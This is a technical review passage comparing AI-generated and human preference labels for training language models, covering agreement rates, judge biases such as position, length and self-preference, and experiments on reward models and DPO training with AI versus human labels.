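*AlpacaFarm* (2023) offers a direct test of the claim that AI labels are less noisy. Its researchers wanted to simulate annotators cheaply, so they had to measure how people differed from models. They hired 16 Mechanical Turk workers who had agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time on a qualification test. To measure noise, they checked how often a single label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source:

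| Source of labels | Disagreement with its own majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 10% |
| Pool of 13 AI labellers with different models and prompts | 26% |
| Human annotators | 35% |

GPT-4 was far more consistent than people, in line with the rule of thumb. But much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers varied the model and the wording of the prompt. An AI labeller's verdicts can be stable because the prompt has stayed the same, and some will reverse if the wording changes.

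The researchers had to add noise to make the AI labels behave like human ones in training, so they flipped a quarter of the AI labels at random. A familiar problem with human data is that the trained model keeps gaining reward while its answers get worse. Their simulation reproduced this problem only with a more varied pool of labels.

The AI and human labels were nearly equally accurate. The AI pool agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. The majority also makes mistakes, so neither figure could be near 100%. If the annotators' errors were independent, each person was right about 74% of the time and the majority about 83%, so even a perfect labeller would have agreed with the majority only about 83% of the time. On the same assumptions, the AI pool was right about 73% of the time.

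An AI labeller from 2023 was therefore roughly as good as one crowdworker, and cost $12 per 1,000 labels instead of $300. A lab could get better labels by having two more crowdworkers label the same items, but running GPT-4 on them again wouldn't help much.

### Agreement on ordinary chat

The best-known comparison of human and AI labels uses MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

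Those figures leave out ties and every case where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. With these included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%. The 85% figure covers only 64% of the comparisons, because GPT-4 or the annotator had no clear preference in the rest.

GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other if everyone's mistakes were random and GPT-4 made fewer of them. With the formula above, the 81% agreement between people implies that each person was right 89% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% agreement with them implies that it was right 94% of the time. The 94% figure is probably too high, because GPT-4 and the annotators may have shared some biases, and the formula treats the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy.

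The agreement also depended on which models wrote the answers. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were closely matched. When a lab labels two answers from its latest model, the answers are usually closely matched too.

More recent studies report high agreement between AI and human labels, but mostly because the tasks have definite answers. *GuessArena* (2025), an evaluation built around a guessing game, found that GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 92% of 1,200 examples. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) checked an automated grader on a random sample of about 100 answers from a test of long-term memory. The grader agreed with one person on 92.9% of answers and with another on 90.6%, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.7%.

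These results suggest that current AI graders are about as reliable as a person at deciding whether a short answer is correct. They provide much less evidence about how well graders can judge which of two good letters a reader would prefer, the kind of judgment RLHF was meant for.

### Agreement on expert work

*GDPval* (2025) comes closer to what labs now pay experts for. OpenAI had professionals compare finished work from their own occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets, without telling them who or what had made it. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader OpenAI trained for the task agreed with them 66% of the time.

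The five-point gap may understate the difference in quality, because the experts' own mistakes hide part of it. If every comparison had two options and all mistakes were independent, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time. The grader would then have been right about 75% of the time.

The grader is still far cheaper. At Mercor's average expert rate plus a vendor's margin, one expert comparison costs more than $160, which could buy thousands of automated comparisons.

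Medicine has better data on disagreement, thanks to HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote criteria for good answers to health questions. Physicians also judged whether sample answers met some of the criteria, and researchers used a measure called macro F1 to compare those judgments with a model's. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, macro F1 scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two scores. This stops a grader from doing well by always choosing the more common verdict. If physicians mark 90% of criteria as met and a grader marks all of them as met, the grader agrees with the physicians 90% of the time but gets a macro F1 of only 0.47.

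*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. The paper argues that GPT-4.1's score mainly reflects the physicians' own disagreement, which occurs in about 22.5% of cases and limits how well any grader can do. That's a fair point, but a high overall score could also come from the easy cases. The paper suggests testing graders on the cases where physicians disagree.

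*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, gives a more direct comparison. On 52 cases that also appear in the HealthBench physician data, English-language graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The sample is small, but the gap is in the same direction as GDPval's.

Several other fields show the same general pattern:

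| Source | What people and the AI judged | AI with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* | Chat answers, without ties | 85% | 81% |
| *AlpacaFarm* | Answers to instructions | 65% (with the majority of three) | 66% (with the majority of three) |
| *GDPval* | Professional work, compared | 66% | 71% |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Criteria for health answers | Macro F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 | Macro F1 of 0.728 |
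| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) | Scores for answers to business cases | 40% within 10 points | 46.7% within 10 points |
| *MKA* (2026) | Pass-or-fail criteria for professional tasks | 96.2% | 99.8% |

MKA's 96.2% is the highest AI score in the table, but it is also the clearest evidence of AI mistakes. The experts almost never disagreed with each other, so noise in their labels can't explain why the AI differed from them on nearly 4% of verdicts. On GDPval, however, a large share of the disagreement between the grader and the experts probably comes from the experts. A low agreement rate on a hard task can therefore be weaker evidence about the AI than a high rate on an easy task.

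Where experts disagree a lot, their average is a better standard than any one of them. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a project on German tax law, had three people with a background in the subject grade 20 statements, and all three gave the same grade to only three. Even so, an AI grader ranked answers in much the same order as the experts' average scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.718 across 59 evaluations. Averaging had removed some of the experts' noise, which brought their scores closer to the AI grader's. This is encouraging for AI labels, although an AI grader can rank answers well and still share the experts' blind spots.

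The business study found that the AI judge was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than people. This matters a good deal if a score decides whether an answer passes, but less for preference labels, because a judge that adds six points to both answers still prefers the same one. Biases damage preference labels when they help one answer in a pair more than the other.

### Position, length and self-preference

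In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, researchers measured the preference for whichever answer comes first by showing judges pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5 in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% |

The test was deliberately hard, since even people would struggle to choose between some of the answers, and the models are long out of date. But *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on long conversations, reports that models trained specially as judges still have position, knowledge and format biases.

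Asking the labeller to judge each pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the verdicts differ, is a good remedy for position bias, but it doubles the cost. Putting the answers in random order and asking once is cheaper, and AlpacaEval, a toolkit for automated comparisons, does this by default. The labeller still favours the first answer, but each answer is equally likely to come first, so the bias becomes noise that averages out over many pairs.

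Giving GPT-4 three worked examples of good judgments raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but made each request four times as expensive. The examples could also have introduced new biases, and more consistent labels are not necessarily more accurate.

Bias toward longer answers is harder to deal with. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested for it by padding 23 answers that contained lists, adding to each a reworded copy of its own list. The longer version contained nothing new, so a judge should never have preferred it. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two.

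Crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm preferred longer answers, as did AI labellers, so a high agreement rate between the two wouldn't reveal this bias towards length. A lab can't simply penalise length, because longer answers often cover more and are better as a result. It can use padding tests to check whether a labeller rewards words that add nothing. It can also compare answers of similar length, as AlpacaFarm tried to do by limiting ChatGPT and GPT-4 answers to under 1,000 characters.

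Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing, is difficult to prove. Researchers usually check whether a model wins more often when it is the judge than when people are. In the MT-Bench comparison, GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers couldn't settle the matter because they had too little data and couldn't rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Lambert cites later research that found models favouring their own answers.

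The obvious remedy for self-preference is a judge from a different developer. When the grader and a tested model come from the same company, *JHealthBench-L* also reports how that model ranks under a second grader. A lab that wants AI labels may find this less convenient, because its best available labeller is often its own model. If it uses that model to compare two answers from a closely related model, self-preference may help both about equally and do little harm. The risk is greater when one of the answers comes from another company's model or from a person.

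Taking a majority vote of several models' labels improves agreement with people, but less than it would if the models' mistakes were independent. In *GuessArena*, two of the alternatives to GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, each agreed with people about 88% of the time. A majority vote of all the models except GPT-4o agreed with people 90.6% of the time. With independent mistakes, a majority vote of three labellers who were each 88% accurate would be right about 96% of the time. Errors in the human labels may explain some of the gap, but the models probably also made many of the same mistakes.

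AI labellers, like people, can also be misled by a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise get right. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4 accepted incorrect answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, including on a problem it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to work out its own solution before judging cut the failures to six, though it often copied the mistake from the answer it was judging. Failures fell to three when GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate request and was then given that solution to compare against.

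## Do models trained on AI labels turn out as good?

On public data, models trained on AI labels have usually turned out about as good as models trained on human labels, and sometimes better. Frontier labs still pay for human labels, so either they are wasting money or human labels have some benefit that the public experiments don't show.

### The same comparisons, labelled twice

The most direct comparison is still *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Google researchers took pairs of answers that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google language model from 2023, label them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller version of the same model.

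For summarisation, Google used good human labels from OpenAI's carefully run 2020 project, which collected 92,000 comparisons. For helpful and harmless chat, it used more than 40,000 comparisons for each task from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

New annotators then judged the finished models, with three people assessing each item. They ranked summaries and helpful replies, and marked each reply in the harmlessness test as harmful or not. The baseline was a model that had learned from example answers but hadn't been through RLHF. Because the trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, the researchers also estimated what the results would have been with answers of equal length:

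| Task | Measure | Result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI labels beat baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human labels beat baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful chat | AI labels beat baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful chat | Human labels beat baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful chat | AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
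| Harmless chat | Harmless replies, AI labels | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless chat | Harmless replies, human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless chat | Harmless replies, baseline | 64% | 64% |

On summaries and helpfulness, the differences between models trained on human labels and models trained on AI labels are too small to be statistically significant. The result on summaries is more impressive, since the human labels there were about as careful as any that have been published. On harmlessness, the models trained on AI labels did clearly better. Poor human labels may explain this, as Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. But Anthropic's workers also produced the helpfulness labels, and models trained on those did about as well as models trained on AI labels.

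The tie is odd, because the AI labels produced worse reward models. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices 79.3% of the time, against 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. On helpfulness, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. This may be because the reward models trained on human labels had partly learned the habits of annotators whose choices were also in the test. That could raise their test scores without making other people like the finished model more.

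An AI labeller's agreement with human annotators also did not reliably predict how well a model trained on its labels would perform. PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78.0% of summary comparisons and PaLM 2 XS on only 62.7%. The researchers measured agreement on pairs where the annotators had been confident, which makes both figures higher. But a summariser trained on the small model's labels beat the baseline 68% of the time. After correcting for length, it won 59% of the time, the same as a summariser trained on the large model's labels.

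In another test, PaLM 2 L labelled data using two different prompts, and its labels agreed with people's 76.1% of the time with the first and 78.0% with the second. Annotators preferred the model trained on the second prompt's labels 59% of the time. Choosing a labeller by its agreement rate could therefore easily lead to the wrong choice, since a 15-point loss in agreement did little damage in one experiment while a two-point gain helped noticeably in this one.

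AI labellers are also faster than annotators. A lab that relies on people has to wait for the next delivery of labels, while an AI labeller can grade answers during training. The Google team tried this by dropping the reward model and having PaLM 2 XS grade each new answer from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, so an even split between 7 and 8 became 7.5. Annotators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a model trained the usual way on PaLM 2 XS's labels, or 56% after the length correction. The researchers think this is partly because the feedback stays up to date as the model being trained changes.

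They also trained a reward model on the human and AI labels together, but it didn't help. The combined model beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model that used human labels alone, a difference within the margin of error. But they had pooled the two sets without checking which comparisons people judged better than the AI did.

### AI labels against public human datasets

In 2024, a research group downloading a single dataset was usually better off choosing one with AI labels than one with human labels. This was largely because of *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from a range of models on several qualities.

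A reward model trained on those scores alone, starting from Meta's Llama 2 13B, picked the answer people had preferred 66.8% of the time on average across four benchmarks of human preference. That was more than six points ahead of earlier open reward models. Mixing in other open preference datasets added three or four points. Meta's private reward model for Llama 2 still did better, but it was much larger and was trained on more than a million human comparisons, and we can't tell whether its size or the human data made the difference.

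Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared 14 datasets on equal terms. They started each time from Tülu 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, with this penalty for each pair:

penalty = −log sigmoid(β × (log(chosen now / chosen before) − log(rejected now / rejected before)))

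"Now" is the probability the model gives an answer during training, and "before" is the probability it gave that answer at the start. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the penalty is about 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the penalty falls to about 0.63 with β at 0.1, and training continues in that direction.

Ivison and colleagues then averaged results from 11 benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table gives some of their results, including those for Nectar, another large AI-labelled dataset:

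| Training data | Who judged the answers | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Website visitors | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | Crowdworkers | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, AI version | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| Anthropic's public labels | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 |
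| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

UltraFeedback scored highest, 1.8 points above Nectar and 2.9 above Anthropic's labels, the best human-labelled set. Anthropic's labels did no better when the researchers cut them to the same number of pairs as UltraFeedback. With PPO, the reinforcement learning method OpenAI used in its early RLHF work, UltraFeedback's lead over Anthropic's labels grew to 4.3 points (62.2 to 57.9).

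Some of that lead comes from the instruction-following score, which relies partly on an LLM judge and so may favour a model trained on an LLM's preferences. Without that category, UltraFeedback still leads Anthropic's labels by about 2.1 points, down from 2.9.

But these datasets differ in nearly every way, including the prompts and the models that wrote the answers. The two versions of AlpacaFarm are much more alike, and there the gap is only 0.7 points, though the AI-labeled one has twice as many labels. Neither version changed the model much.

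Results with HelpSteer suggest that how labelers are asked to judge responses matters more than whether they are humans or AI models. Training on its 9,270 pairs worked as well as training on an Anthropic dataset 17 times the size. HelpSteer's human annotators rated several qualities of each response separately, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. When Ivison and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's separate ratings with GPT-4's single overall rating, the trained model's average score fell from 61.0 to 60.3.

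Training on Chatbot Arena's votes made the model considerably worse. Its safety score dropped from 91.8 to 58.1, and Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers who vote on the site prefer more toxic answers. Human labels range from a visitor's casual vote to an hour of an expert's time, and UltraFeedback has beaten only the cheaper kinds.

### Sending people the hard pairs

Google's attempt to combine human and AI labels probably failed because people are too scarce to spend on pairs that a model would get right anyway. Suppose a lab has 10,000 pairs, of which 8,000 are easy and 2,000 are hard. Its AI labeller is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and a single annotator is right on 76% of both. The lab can afford 2,000 human labels:

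| Who labels what | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| AI labels everything | 88.0% |
| People label 2,000 pairs chosen at random | 85.6% |
| People label the 2,000 hard pairs | 91.2% |

Human labels spread at random make the dataset worse, because most of them replace more accurate AI labels. Using the same number of human labels on the hard pairs improves it. The figures are invented, and they assume that people are good at labeling pairs the model often gets wrong. If annotators are also right on only 60% of the hard pairs, paying for their labels doesn't improve the dataset.

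The lab also has to find the hard pairs. To work on this, Miranda and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with both human and AI labels for the same comparisons. They trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be for a given split of the comparisons between human and AI labels, then used its predictions to choose which comparisons people should label and which AI should label. Lambert sums up this line of work by saying that the best mix uses people for the hard cases and AI for most of the others.

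Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, found a way to spot hard pairs without having human labels to begin with. Their procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair from a short description of the task.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, then use it to score the same pairs.
3. They sort the pairs by how far the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o chose answer A, and the reward model gives A 0.4 and B 1.9, the label is suspicious.
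4. They reverse the most suspicious labels automatically and send the next most suspicious pairs to people.
5. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, plus the AI labels that the old reward model agreed with most. Then they go back to step 3.

This works because a reward model learns the patterns that most of its training labels share. If GPT-4o is right about most pairs, its mistakes tend not to fit those patterns.

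Xu and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's 161,000 public comparisons and OpenAI's 93,000 summary comparisons. They used human labels for 6% of the first dataset and 7% of the second, or roughly 9,700 and 6,500 labels. The final reward model then relabelled everything, and they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the result with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often each trained model beat the version from before preference training:

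| Labels | Anthropic's chats | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF outperformed the full set of human labels with a small fraction of the effort, which is the paper's main claim. But Xu and colleagues simulated the human corrections instead of hiring annotators, which complicates that claim. They took the corrections from the labels already in the datasets, after training a reward model on all of those labels and reversing the ones it disagreed with (25% of Anthropic's and 20% of OpenAI's). The 6% of labels that RLTHF used were therefore cleaner than the ones people gave, and cleaning them had required the other 94%.

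They defend this by arguing that annotators with less to do would make fewer mistakes. That's plausible, but 25% is a lot of mistakes to assume away. A real lab with 9,700 ordinary crowdworker labels should expect a smaller gain.

I take two other results from the paper more seriously. After five rounds of the procedure without human labels, the reward model's accuracy on Anthropic's data was still about 75%, while with human labels it rose to nearly 88%. Repeating the procedure therefore didn't correct the errors in the AI labels, and the improvement depended on information from the human labels. The table also compares GPT-4o's labels with the unaltered human labels. GPT-4o's labels did worse by 1.8 points on chats and 0.2 on summaries. With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate could be off by about 1.5 points either way, so this is another near tie.

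### People as examiners

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave people a different role. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and set out to find the good ones.

Annotators first checked a small, varied set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult a chatbot but not rely on it entirely, so even the human labels had some AI help. The researchers used the human-checked pairs mainly to test the reward model, and trained it on pairs that language models had labelled.

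They repeated the process for eight rounds. Whenever the reward model got a human-checked pair wrong, the researchers searched for eight similar unchecked pairs. When it got the pair right, they searched for fewer the more confident it was, such as four when it gave the right answer a 60% chance and one at 90%. Several strong language models then labelled the new pairs, and the researchers combined their labels. The prompts included similar human-checked pairs as examples, so one human judgment could shape many AI labels.

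This produced about a million pairs. The researchers used their reward models and language models to filter and relabel the remaining tens of millions, with no people involved, and ended up with 26 million pairs.

Skywork's reward model trained on the resulting data, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. Skywork's smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9%, about the same as GPT-4o.

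Liu and colleagues report that experiments with parts of the pipeline removed confirm that the human labels are important. They didn't train a comparison model on human labels alone, which would have been very expensive at this scale. One of the seven benchmarks, RM-Bench, allows a rough comparison. Skywork's model scored 82.6%, and Nvidia had reported 82.4% for a model trained on about 40,000 human-labelled pairs. The two started from different base models, so the scores aren't conclusive, but 40,000 careful human labels seem to be enough to train a strong model.

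### What open recipes use now

Most well-known open models were trained on preference pairs that no human annotator saw. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 used roughly UltraFeedback's method. Several models answer a prompt, another model scores the answers, and the developers pair a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

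The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, did without even an AI labeller. They took one answer from a large model and one from a small model of the same family, and assumed the large model's was better, so the labels cost nothing. This method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is.

Melikidze and colleagues tested both methods against a more selective one. They had 30 open models answer about 60,000 prompts, and trained a small group of reward predictors to estimate each answer's score and how uncertain that score was. For each prompt, their software then picked the two answers whose scores could plausibly differ most. If answer A scores between 1.5 and 2.5, and answer B between −0.5 and 1.5, the largest plausible gap is 3. A language model scored both answers on four qualities, and the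 answer with the higher average became the preferred one.

They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on each set of pairs with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. They also trained a separate reward model on each set and tested it on RewardBench 2. The figures are gains in percentage points:

| How the pairs were chosen | Trained model, average gain | Reward model, gain |
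|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Large Qwen3 model over small one, no labeller | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Delta learning did best for the trained model, though much of its lead came from the chat test, which uses an LLM judge. For the reward model it did far worse than picking pairs at random. The selective method was good at both, and with 5,000 to 10,000 of its pairs the trained model beat one that had learned from 60,000 random pairs. (Reward models needed about 40,000.)

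Melikidze and colleagues get excellent results by avoiding hard comparisons altogether, whereas in RLTHF Xu and colleagues pay people to label the hardest ones. An AI labeller rarely goes wrong when one answer is much better, so a developer who can train on such pairs has little reason to hire human labellers.

The catch is that the better answer has to come from somewhere. An 8-billion-parameter model can learn from the answers of a 32-billion-parameter one. The same goes for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher, and which Lambert reports has become very popular in recent open-weight models. In the current version, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each word as it goes:

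score of a word = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a word a 60% chance and the student gives it 30%, the score is about 0.69, and training makes the student more likely to use that word. Scoring each word provides much more feedback than one preference label for a whole answer. Lambert's examples include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2-Flash, whose developers train separate expert models and then distil them into one.

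Open developers who train on AI labels may still be using human preferences indirectly, because the model that labels their data may itself have learned from human labels. GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, certainly had. Its labels reflected some of the human judgement OpenAI had paid annotators for, and researchers got the benefit at a tiny fraction of the price. Google's experiment is an exception, since the PaLM 2 models it used as labellers hadn't been through reinforcement learning.

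A few companies that release models have bought human labels directly, including Nvidia for its HelpSteer datasets and Meta, on a large scale, for Llama. Llama 3.1 went through six rounds of preference data. In a 2024 post on Interconnects, Lambert described preference labels as the only human data left in the standard training recipe, because models had become better than people at writing the example answers. Apple's report from the same year mentions both human and synthetic data.

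### Why do frontier labs still pay people?

Lambert estimated in that post, partly from rumours, that Meta had probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1. He also quoted Thomas Scialom, who led the alignment work on Llama 3, as saying he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences rather than on example answers. Nvidia had replaced much of its human data with synthetic data for Nemotron, and Lambert observed that people didn't rate the model as highly as Llama. This is weak evidence against synthetic data, because the two models differed in many other ways.

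Lambert reports that labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In the clearest recent example, Meta relied mainly on trained annotators for its social chat project, even though it had millions of users to learn from.

These companies still buy human labels, which is a reasonable argument against the academic results. They can run experiments that universities can't, and they would save money by dropping labels that don't work. But they might keep buying for several other reasons.

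Lambert suggests that the value may lie in the prompts. An annotator who chats with a new model produces fresh conversations as well as labels, and a lab could want the conversations more. Google's experiment shows that a lab could in principle keep the prompts and answers, replace the human labels with AI labels, and lose little. But once an annotator has written a message and read both replies, asking which she prefers adds almost nothing to the cost, so a lab would have little reason not to ask.

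He also mentions feedback that users give without meaning to. This may well be part of the labs' advantage, but users provide it for free, so it can't explain why labs pay annotators. If anything, Meta's experience suggests that they do so because user feedback is too noisy.

Expert work explains more of the spending. On the professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, experts agreed with each other more often than an automated grader agreed with them, so a lab has good reason to pay lawyers and doctors. But much of that money buys rubrics, worked answers and training environments, so a lab can spend a hundred million dollars with data vendors and still have a model label ordinary chat comparisons.

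Labs also need people to check their AI labellers. Lambert notes that automated judges make scoring cheap, but that benchmarks still rely on human judgments. These checks can't account for much spending. To measure a labeller's agreement with people to within two percentage points, when the true rate is around 75%, a lab needs about 1,800 human labels, which cost $9,000 at $5 each.

I think the most important point is that a frontier lab has no stronger model to learn from. GPT-4 labelled answers for a 13-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o for a 3-billion-parameter model, and PaLM 2 L for PaLM 2 XS. A lab training the best model in the world can use that model's own judgments instead, and Google's results with PaLM 2 XS suggest that this works better than one would expect. But a model that misses a flaw when it writes an answer may also miss it when it judges the answer, so an outside opinion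 is worth paying for to catch such flaws.

Another possibility is that human labels help only slightly and labs buy them anyway. The public experiments could easily miss an improvement of two or three points, which a company would be glad to have. Meta's $20 million would be about 0.2% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. At that price, a lab has reason to buy human labels even if it only thinks they might be better.

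## Are the published comparisons fair?

No published study seems to have compared AI labels with the human labels that frontier labs buy today. The studies that found AI labels to be about as good as human ones took their human labels from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, Anthropic's crowdworkers or Mechanical Turk. Anyone who concludes from these studies that a lab could replace its own annotators is assuming that the lab's annotators are no better than the ones in the studies.

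Lambert says no study has mapped the balance between human and AI labels across all subjects, which he attributes to academics' trouble getting good human data.

### How much human labels can vary

An experiment at Skywork AI suggests that the assumption is risky. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions. For the first set, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also saw notes from a language model on the type of task, what the user probably wanted and how to judge that particular pair. For the third, they followed the company's full protocol of searches and code checks. The researchers then measured how much each set improved a reward model's average benchmark score:

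| What the annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

In a separate experiment in the same paper, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points. A researcher who compared that with the 0.4-point gain from the most basic human labels would have reported a tie. Compared with the full protocol, the same AI labels would have scored about three points lower.

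That comparison is rough. The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points for reasons unrelated to the annotators' work, so the gain of 0.4 may not reflect better labeling. Annotators under the full protocol also had help from AI tools, so the 3.2 points can't be credited to them alone. But the gap between the best and worst human labels here is much larger than the gaps most public studies report between people and AI.

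Defenders of AI labels can fairly reply that nobody has shown publicly that the labs' human labels are any better. The labs keep their labels secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they are good or poor. The figures that labs did publish in 2022 weren't especially impressive, and Lambert thinks companies have wasted millions of dollars on labels they never used.

AI labellers have also improved since the main training experiments, which used models such as PaLM 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *AltRA-Test* includes results for much newer models on MultiPref, a set of preference labels. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.28, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Replacing one of every three human labels with a label from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra instead lowered it to 0.24. Gemini therefore seems to match the annotators' shared judgment more closely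 than a typical annotator does.

That is progress, but MultiPref didn't use a frontier lab's annotators either. Labs may have improved their human labels over the same period, and outsiders can't tell which side has improved more.

### What else differs between the datasets

Even among studies of public labels, few change only the labeller. Google's experiment came closest, because it relabelled the same pairs. Most studies compare whole datasets that differ in several ways at once.

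Prompts are the most obvious difference between the datasets. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. If a team trains on the full dataset and then uses TruthfulQA to compare it with Anthropic's labels, the model trained on UltraFeedback has already seen some of the questions, which gives it an advantage unrelated to who labelled the answers. The team can remove those prompts, but it can't easily remove subtler differences, such as one dataset having more programming questions.

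The answers usually come from other models as well. Google's summary labels covered text from OpenAI's models, and Google used the labels to train PaLM 2, so both the human and the AI labels were off-policy. This seems fair because it handicaps both sides equally, but it may also make a tie more likely. If a reward model scores text unlike its training data, small differences in label quality may hardly matter. A lab that labels its own model's answers might find a difference that Google couldn't detect in its experiment.

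Datasets also differ in size. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, AlpacaFarm's AI-labelled version had about twice as many pairs as the human-labelled one. Comparing equal numbers of labels would show whose individual labels are better, and it favours people. A lab with a fixed budget needs to know which labels give better results for the same money, and that comparison favours AI. At an illustrative $5 per human label and one cent per AI label, the price of 10,000 human labels buys five million AI labels. Comparing existing datasets without matching either size or budget doesn't properly answer either question.

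Vague instructions can skew a comparison in a less visible way. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Their labels will conflict even if each annotator is consistent, so checking whether people repeat their own answers won't expose the problem. An AI labeller with a clear prompt will then look better by comparison.

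Researchers can also revise the AI labeller's instructions. Google tried more than one prompt for its labeller, and the choice noticeably affected the trained model. The human labels came from projects that had finished years ago, so nobody could go back and explain the task better to the people who made them.

Many AI labellers were themselves trained on human labels, including GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback. Comparing UltraFeedback with Anthropic's public labels is therefore partly a comparison of OpenAI's annotators with Anthropic's crowdworkers. UltraFeedback's success doesn't show that OpenAI could have done without human labels.

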